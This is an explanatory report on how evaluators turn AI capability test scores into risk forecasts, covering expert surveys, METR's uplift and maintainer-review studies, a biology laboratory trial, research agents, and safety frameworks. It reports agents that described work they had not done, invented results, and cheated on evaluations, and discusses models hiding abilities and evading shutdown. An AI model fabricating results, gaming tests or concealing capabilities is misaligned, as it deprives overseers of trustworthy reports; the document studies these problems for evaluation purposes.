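The company could at least check whether experts' estimates are consistent. After models matched the virologists, we might expect estimates of the yearly risk to rise towards 1.5 per cent. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median answer was still 0.3 per cent. Among those who repeated the survey after learning the disappointing trial result, the median fell to 0.2 per cent. The surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, and the 1.5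 per cent estimate also assumed other capabilities. Still, the difference suggests that the original conditional estimate may not be a reliable guide to what experts will believe once the condition is met.

### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

Biorisk surveys ask for the final risk directly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, instead break it into smaller estimates. They model nine kinds of cyberattack and calculate the expected yearly loss from each as

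loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The first step is to estimate each factor without AI, using past incidents and expert review. Experts then consider a benchmark task and estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve it but nothing harder. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of passing each stage of the attack. To carry the experts' uncertainty into the final estimate, a computer draws random values from one expert's ranges, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times across all the experts.

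Small disagreements about individual factors become a large disagreement when the factors are multiplied. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attacks a year, 5 per cent of attacks succeed and each success costs $200,000, for a yearly loss of $10 million. If AI raises all four factors by half, the loss is about $51 million. If it doubles them, the loss is $160 million.

Nine human experts estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five cybersecurity experts. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower, and the resulting increases in total risk could differ more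 than tenfold.

In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce risk. This was partly an artefact of the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which removed some very large losses and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and see the main benefit as showing experts where they disagree. They compared experts with the group's consensus, not with known answers, and note that everyone might be far from the truth.

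Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts against known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked a simulated panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. Across three benchmarks, the two leading models they tested were off by an average of 4 to 6 points, while guessing the average of the other scores was off by 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions became almost useless, so the panel was using the evidence.

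On one benchmark, though, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is the situation the company faces with its next model. The test also covers the wrong part of the risk model. Predicting benchmark scores well is weak evidence that someone can estimate the number of ransomware groups, which is where the human and simulated experts disagreed. Attack counts or insurance losses that the experts hadn't seen would make better seed questions.

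### Whether skill carries over to unprecedented events

The most direct test comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers. The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, so more accurate forecasters did not tend to give higher or lower risk estimates than the others.

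This doesn't prove that skill fails to carry over, since nobody knows the right long-term answers. Participants' accuracy also varied little between groups, and 38 questions give a noisy measure of it, so a real relationship could be hard to detect. But the result means the company can't settle an argument about catastrophic risk by siding with whoever has the better short-term record.

On questions about rare events, a forecaster who always says the event won't happen can look skilled. Suppose 20 events each have an independent 2 per cent chance of happening. There is a 67 per cent chance that none of them happens, in which case someone who said 0 per cent every time scores better than someone who correctly said 2 per cent. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many of the questions asked about unlikely events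 that didn't occur.

The choice of seed questions can also change whether experts or superforecasters score better. On four AI benchmark questions in the tournament, subject experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent from superforecasters. In the survey about novices in the laboratory, superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16 per cent for the group with AI, compared with 40 per cent from virologists. The groups in that survey were small and the differences weren't statistically significant. But both results would fit a tendency among superforecasters to expect less from AI, which makes them more accurate only when AI performs poorly.

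The company's estimate of catastrophic risk might rise if it chose its seed questions from benchmarks, because that would give more weight to people who expect a lot from AI, and might fall if it chose them from laboratory trials. It should therefore write both kinds of question, calculate the weights separately for each and publish both risk estimates. If the estimates differ widely, they depend mostly on the company's choice of questions, and more seed questions of the same kind won't fix that.

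## Comparing test results with measured real-world effects

Evaluators can't observe the disasters they worry about, but they can measure smaller effects of the same abilities, such as whether a software project accepts a model's code, how much time a developer saves, or how many laboratory steps a novice completes. For most capability estimates, these are the closest available data on real-world outcomes.

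Each kind of effect tests a different link between a score and a claim about risk. Reviews by maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, show whether a test that the code has passed rewards the right thing. Timing developers shows whether a model's skill helps the people who use it, and a laboratory trial shows whether good written answers lead to practical success. Research projects that aren't graded automatically show whether performance on tidy tasks extends to open-ended ones. None of these tests the last link, from what people can do with AI to how much harm they cause, which still rests on expert estimates.

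### Code that passes the tests but fails review

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, grades each fix by running automated tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 fixes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. About nine in ten of these fixes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had originally accepted, and METR did not tell them who had written each fix.

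The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human fixes, so some rejections reflect personal taste. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after that correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and the gap ranged from 18 to 43 points across projects.

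METR also converted both sets of results into 50 per cent time horizons.

| Model | Time horizon, automatic tests (minutes) | Time horizon, maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

METR estimates the overstatement for Sonnet 4.5 at about sevenfold. Calculated from the rounded figures, it is about twofold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and twentyfold for GPT-5. The maintainers judged GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. All these horizons are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but the ratio clearly varies between models, so evaluators can't rely on a single value.

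The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Across all five models, acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not state of the art on this benchmark at release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

Part of the gap comes from elicitation. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise the code after a first review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. OpenAI warns that automatic tests can also reject valid solutions, because they were written to check one particular change. METR found little sign of this. Maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and they would have accepted a fix for only one of those issues.

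If maintainers judged the imaginary company's 30 passes by their usual standards, they would accept about 15, and the score would fall from 75 per cent to just under 40. That is useful to know before selling the model for programming work. But the same reduction would be wrong for a hacking test, because an attacker's exploit has to work but doesn't have to follow a project's style guide.

### Time saved by developers

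A model that writes unacceptable code might still save its user time. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval: 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers still believed AI had made them faster. The best models of the time could fix 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified issues unaided, so a forecast based on that benchmark would probably have wrongly predicted a speedup.

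METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less time (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who joined said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

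Leaving out tasks where AI helps makes AI look less helpful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. Across all ten, AI saves 25 per cent. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks where AI helps from the study, the remaining seven take 70 hours without AI and 60 with it, a saving of 14 per cent. Unfinished work can have a similar effect. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. If they gave up on the slowest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was.

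METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggest. The trial can't show how much larger, because the developers and tasks needed to measure the difference are missing. It is unclear which way other problems bias the estimate. Developers who run several agents at once find it hard to say how long any one task took. Some also choose different tasks when they have AI, so the hours they save may not be worth the same as the hours they used to spend. For this reason, METR's later survey of AI users has separate questions about gains in speed and gains in value (METR, 2026).

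A newer design avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI and varying only the model, which also leaves participants little reason to drop out. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8. But this is a pilot with a single task, and AI does best on tasks like this one that have a number to optimise. The trial also doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

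### From faster coding to faster research

Even a perfect measurement of coding speed would not show how much faster a whole research project goes. METR (2026) models a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and other work. The researcher's total output rises by a factor of

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)),

where β is the share of time that went on coding before AI, g is the speedup in coding, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. The formula assumes that the researcher divides the time as well as possible both before and after.

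Suppose coding took half the researcher's time before AI made it ten times faster. Output rises 2.3-fold if extra code is a poor substitute for thinking and planning (σ = 0.5), but 5.5-fold if it is a good substitute (σ = 2). METR doesn't know which value is right for AI research, so it tests a range of values. The right value cannot be determined from a coding trial of any size.

### Novices in a laboratory

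*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial whose results the superforecasters and experts had overestimated. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Neither group received protocols or training on the equipment.

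The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded at all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within what chance could produce.

The models may still have helped. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent, just short of statistical significance. In a pooled analysis of all five tasks, which they added after seeing the data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.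 That range makes a very large average effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a doubling.

On computer-based biology tests, AI help made a much larger difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On a virology troubleshooting test, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

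Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why good benchmark results might not carry over to the laboratory. Laboratory work depends on manual skill and visual judgement that written questions don't test, and novices may be bad at getting useful answers from a model. Novices in the computer-based study got plenty of useful answers, which counts somewhat against the second reason, but they were given questions, while people in the laboratory had to work out what to ask. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the group with AI never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

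The trial began with Anthropic's Claude 4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series, all without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. GPT-5 was added on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. All of these models are now more than a year old. METR's time horizon for Opus 4.6, published in the same month as the trial's results, was already several times GPT-5's, although time horizons measure software work.

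The models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, which held participants back. This may also be less of a problem now, since newer systems built for biology make far fewer such errors, according to Hong and colleagues. People have also had another year to learn how to use AI. These changes all suggest that the effect would be larger today, but the trial can't show by how much. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

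### Research that no program can mark

AI companies use capability tests to judge whether models could soon take over AI research. In most of those tests, the model tries to improve a numerical score, but much research has no such score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tried a different kind of test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers online. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results like conference submissions.

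The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments on rented processors, without help with the research itself. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The problem was the agents' research judgement. They began with ideas similar to the authors', then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, often for the same faults the authors later found, the agents added caveats and kept going.

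The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. To check whether the scaffold had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw most of them again. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

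A larger test in the natural sciences had similar results. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied 15 unpublished research directions, each with conditions that an acceptable follow-up paper had to meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, none of which met all the conditions. The agent failed an integrity check in 114 of them, most often because it described work it hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation of this kind in their final papers, perhaps partly because they had told the main agent to check its helpers' work. The helpers did invent results on five occasions.

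Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that need judgement to METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

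These results make it risky to extend a trend in checkable tasks to research as a whole. They are weaker evidence that AI isn't speeding up research, because a person can supply the judgement and leave the engineering to an agent. Under METR's formula, this could more than double a researcher's output even if the models produced no good research ideas.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

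METR tried to measure that speedup inside Anthropic. From August to October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and that it guesses AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

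METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

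The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

This measures test scores, so it can't independently confirm that test scores reflect real-world capability. As with the time horizon trend, the scores could also be rising faster because Anthropic has trained its models more heavily for the kinds of task in the index. METR says the link to broader real-world capability is uncertain.

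Readers can still check some of the argument by plotting the scores of public models themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that these scores alone could instead be read as one jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. If the company later releases those models or close successors, outsiders can test them and see whether the scores match.

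*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

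Readers can also weigh METR's independence. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

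Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure because, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI were redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

Cotra also estimates how much researchers' work would have to speed up for overall progress to double. Suppose half of past progress came from more computing power and half from better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. To allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for algorithms. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in researchers'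 work has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or roughly 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10, because easy improvements run out sooner when progress is fast.

Cotra finds it striking that this figure is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report. The match is weak confirmation. The developers in METR's first trial believed they were faster when they were slower, and METR (2026) found that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If experiments need computing power more than people, the same doubling would require a much larger speedup.

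### Whether a conversion factor exists

| Test result | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 has a 50-minute time horizon under automatic marking | Its time horizon is 8 minutes when maintainers decide |
| The best models of early 2025 fix 40 to 52 per cent of benchmark bugs | Experienced developers take 19 per cent longer with AI |
| AI raises novices' accuracy on biology tests from about 5 to over 17 per cent | Laboratory completion is 5.2 per cent with AI and 6.6 without |

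Evaluators can't derive a general conversion factor from these pairs. Only the first pair scores the same work in two ways, and even there the ratio between the scores ranged from about 2 to 20 across five models. In the second, the test score was respectable but the measured effect was negative. In the third, the two studies used different people, tasks and models, so the ratio of their results would be meaningless.

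Several of the studies in the table were likely to find small effects, so the table doesn't show that real effects are always smaller than test scores imply. The models in the merge study could not revise their code, most participants in the laboratory study had never done such work, and the second developer trial was missing the tasks where AI helped most. A safety assessor who halved every dangerous-capability score would be assuming that the same limitations apply to attackers.

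A factor can still be useful when an evaluator measures it on the task and model in question. The imaginary company could ask its clients to review the 30 projects its model passed. If they accepted 18, the factor would be 0.6, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.42 to 0.75 because there are so few projects. The company's 75 per cent would fall to 45 per cent, with a range of roughly 32 to 56 per cent before allowing for uncertainty in the 75 itself. Such a review takes perhaps a few weeks, so the company could repeat it for each new model. The laboratory trial took eight weeks and another six months to be published. Trials that slow are better for checking whether a proxy task leaves out something important, such as manual skill, than for correcting the latest model's score.

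## When an unconfirmed estimate is good enough for a decision

Even the quickest of these real-world checks takes weeks, and nobody can run one on a model that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the imaginary company has to decide now whether to start an expensive security upgrade for the model it expects to have in six months. It has a test score, a scaffold comparison and a growth trend, but no real-world outcome to check them against. Earth scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whether a careful method can justify a conclusion that nobody has checked.

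### Whether anyone can validate such a model

The argument began with computer models of natural systems, including models of how radioactive waste would behave at a proposed site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. Researchers often called such models "verified" or "validated". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that these models cannot be verified or validated, because they describe open systems, which things outside the model can always affect.

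In their everyday example, an author says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because the author's mother has died. The statement was incomplete rather than false. A successful prediction is no more conclusive, since finding the author at home wouldn't show that it is raining.

A good fit to past data has the same weakness, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel, making a faulty model look correct. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked earlier models' predictions against what happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, and several were based on records too short to show the full range of natural conditions. More observations, and more varied ones, make a model more probable but never fully confirm it. When public safety is at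 stake, Oreskes and colleagues put the burden on the modeller to show how closely the model matches the world and where it stops matching.

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, agrees that past success doesn't guarantee future success. But because modellers usually know that some of a model's assumptions are false, Parker thinks evaluators should ask whether the model is adequate for a purpose, rather than try to confirm it. A model is adequate if a certain kind of user, using it in a certain way and in certain circumstances, is very likely to achieve a stated goal. For example, a storm-surge model is adequate for warning people if forecasters using it almost always predict correctly whether the water will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours.

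Often nobody can directly test the method behind an estimate. Engineers don't want to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to learn whether their model of drifting radioactive material works. They can test it on other materials in other places, but if the land there is simpler than the land around the reactor, success is only weak evidence that the model will work at the reactor. Password-locked models provide the same kind of indirect test for elicitation, and artificial locks may be easier to overcome than whatever keeps other models from showing their capabilities.

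When the evidence can't support using a model for one purpose, Parker suggests looking for a less demanding purpose that is still useful. A climate model might show what could happen even if it can't predict warming to within a stated margin. Likewise, the company only needs to know whether its next model's time horizon will stay below a danger threshold, not its exact value.

Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to a version of the adequacy-for-purpose view. One group of modellers wanted a waste-site model to be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, which assumes that the regulations are adequate. Similarly, showing that an AI model's time horizon will stay below 160 hours isn't useful if the danger begins at 50. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can also be a poor test when the people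 who generate data are separate from those who use it. METR can't know every decision that will rely on its published time horizons, so the company using them has to judge whether they suit its decision.

The first argument is a good reason never to call a capability forecast validated, but Parker's argument supports using the forecast anyway, provided someone has named the decision and defended the threshold.

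### Errors with a known direction

Parker accepts that a model can be adequate because its errors reliably compensate for each other. Capability tests often contain opposing errors too, but these cancel less reliably. A weak scaffold makes a score too low, while tidy tasks make it overestimate performance on real work. If the two errors happen to cancel, the estimate is accurate, but it stops being accurate when someone builds a better scaffold.

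A safety margin has to cover the amount by which the true value could exceed the estimate. When evaluators know that a step makes the estimate too low, they can correct it upwards. For example, they can measure how much a better scaffold raises the score and multiply the estimate by a factor at least that large. If the factor is too large, the estimate will be too high, which is the safer error. Evaluators still need experiments to set the size of the factor, because knowing the direction of the error isn't enough.

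An evaluator who doesn't know the direction of the error can't do this. The milestone method has errors in both directions, so correcting for only one of them may move the estimate further from the truth. Adding a twofold margin afterwards gives little protection against a thirtyfold shortfall like the one Højmark and colleagues found on their hardest task. A margin could still work if the evaluator had established limits on the error in both directions, but the limit on the dangerous side is missing here.

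### A forecast and what would reverse it

Suppose the company's model has a 50 per cent time horizon of 12 hours. The company allows a factor of 1.5 for better scaffolds and assumes that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, close to the 109 days METR found on its older task suite for models since 2024. Six months is 1.67 doublings, which multiplies the horizon by about 3.2. The forecast is

12 × 1.5 × 3.2 ≈ 57 hours.

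The company assumes that the danger starts at 160 hours. That is 2.8 times the forecast, so the company postpones the upgrade. The table shows how far each assumption would have to change, with the others fixed, to reverse that decision.

| Assumption | Value used | Value that reverses the decision | How plausible that value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 12 hours | 34 hours | Well inside METR's interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours), which also had an estimate of 12 |
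| Gain from better scaffolds | 1.5 times | 4.2 times | Unlikely after a thorough test, but possible if the token budget was also too small |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 1.9 months | Much faster than METR's fastest trend (2.9 months) |
| Time until the next decision | 6 months | 11 months | Certain if the company waits that long |
| Danger threshold | 160 hours | 57 hours | Unknown, because the company assumed it |

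The starting horizon is the least certain of the measured values. If it were 66 hours, the top of the interval for Opus 4.6, the forecast would be over 300 hours. The company should therefore spend its next month on harder tasks rather than on refining the growth curve.

Smaller changes can also add up. A starting horizon of 20 hours, a scaffold gain of 2 or a doubling time of 89 days would each alone leave the forecast below 100 hours, but together they raise it to about 166 hours.

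The threshold also depends on the success rate required. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, a model with a 57-hour horizon would complete about 35 per cent of 160-hour projects, which may be too unreliable for a client but could be enough for an attacker.

Whether a 2.8-fold margin is enough depends on how much being wrong would cost. If the upper half of the company's uncertainty about the starting horizon matches METR's interval for Opus 4.6 and follows a lognormal curve, the model has about a 12 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, even if every other assumption is correct. Suppose a $20 million upgrade would prevent an expected loss of $100 million if the model crossed. The upgrade is worth buying only if the chance of crossing is above 20 per cent, so the company can wait. If the expected loss were $1 billion, the upgrade would be worth buying at any chance above 2 per cent, so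 the company should buy it. Getting the chance down to 2 per cent would take a margin of about sixfold.

### METR's six-month forecast for OpenAI

In November 2025, METR had to make this kind of judgement about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It wanted to know whether, over the next six months, OpenAI's models could make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help.

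METR resampled its data and, in each sample, estimated the model's time horizon and how fast time horizons had grown across OpenAI's earlier models. It started the projected growth 60 days early, in case OpenAI already had a similar model internally by then. It used the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other ways of extrapolating the trend would give less than 20 hours, still below the level it considered necessary for either danger.

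When judging whether a time horizon implied a real danger, METR treated benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability. It did so because earlier agents had solved hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR also reasoned that a tenfold speedup would require almost full automation, since checking and correcting an AI's code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand.

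The direction of the error in going from benchmarks to real work was therefore known, at least for the agents METR had observed, but the direction of any error in the growth trend was not. METR's conclusion of low risk applied only if that trend held. METR described its extrapolation as aggressive but said it could not rule out a break in the trend, such as one caused by a new algorithm or an unusually large increase in computing power. It had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

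The evidence since then is mixed. About three months later, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, already close to the April ceiling, although that model came from Anthropic and METR measured it on a newer task suite. METR's June estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was still below the ceiling if runs with cheating count as failures, but far above it if reviewers discard those runs.

### Declaring the assumptions

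METR listed its main assumptions voluntarily. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to list theirs whenever they use evaluations to claim that a model is safe. Developers would publish the assumptions and a justification for each, unless publication would be dangerous, and outside experts would review them.

For an existing model, the developer would have to show that it had considered every relevant route to harm, that its proxy tasks were valid and that its elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart consider a proxy valid only if a model that fails it is also unable to do the dangerous task. If there is another route to the same harm, failing the proxy doesn't rule the harm out.

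Forecasts need further assumptions. Developers usually look for a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursor has to come first and the gap between the two is large enough for a test to fall inside it. Developers must also track everything that improves their models, including data, algorithms and computing power, and be able to forecast accurately from it. A good record of past forecasts would help, but there may not be many generations of models left in which to build one.

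Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify several of these assumptions for human misuse, where evaluators can try to match what attackers know and can do. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find a way to cause harm that no human would think of. They propose stopping development if an evaluation shows unacceptable danger or the developer can't adequately justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability.

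The rule's proponents say that nobody can currently justify some of the assumptions about autonomous models, so the rule could halt the most advanced development now. They might accept that result, but a rule that no developer can meet treats a company with careful tests the same as one with none. A regulator could still require developers to declare their assumptions, demand stronger safeguards where the justification is weaker, and halt development only if no available safeguard would be enough.

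Another objection, from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one company pauses while others continue, developers with weaker protections set the pace. This is a reason for a company not to promise to pause alone. The objection is weaker against Barnett and Thiergart, who want regulation that would bind every developer under the same government, though it would still apply between countries.

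### Replies to the claim that tests can't rule anything out

Some sceptics think even a perfect list of assumptions wouldn't help. They argue that evaluators would need a theory of how such models work to show that no future prompt or scaffold could make a model do something, and nobody has such a theory. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, since it treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, according to a passage from its framework quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

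A company can base a decision on a probability even though evaluators can't guarantee a limit on what a model can do. For example, they might estimate a 95 per cent chance that nobody will get the model past a given capability level within a year by spending $1 million on elicitation. Evaluators can check such forecasts on older models by measuring how much later techniques improved their performance. The forecasts could still be wrong if a model hides its abilities or if elicitation techniques advance unexpectedly.

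Safety margins allow for some of this error. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Without a number, an outsider can't check whether the company kept that distance.

Testing more often shortens the period a forecast has to cover. In the worked example, retesting every three months instead of every six would cut the allowance for growth from 3.2 to about 1.8, and the forecast from 57 hours to 32. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* proposes cheaper, scalable evaluations to allow more frequent testing, because developers can now improve models often, sometimes without a major new training run. Retesting doesn't help, however, if every test misses the same capabilities.

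A developer can also act before it has proof. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had critical hacking abilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal results and expert opinion.

"Cannot rule out" is a much lower bar for requiring safeguards than "has shown". If safeguards start only when a test proves danger, a company can delay them by testing poorly. Starting them whenever a company can't show that the model is safe means that poor testing brings them forward. This rule also produces more false alarms, which would slow the release of harmless models. Someone must decide what counts as ruling a danger out, and a company that decides alone can set a low standard.

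### What companies and the European Union require

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises in twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The table shows four criteria that bear on capability estimates.

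| Commitment in the framework | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Justify that elicitation is thorough and matches realistic attackers | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| Test at stated intervals | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven at 10% or below |
| Allow for later gains from tools and fine-tuning | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven at 10% or below |
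| Halt development if safeguards fall short | Four companies at 50% | Eight at 25% or below |

These scores measure written commitments, so a company could score well even if its tests were badly designed or it broke its promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. A company with good private procedures but a vague policy would score poorly.

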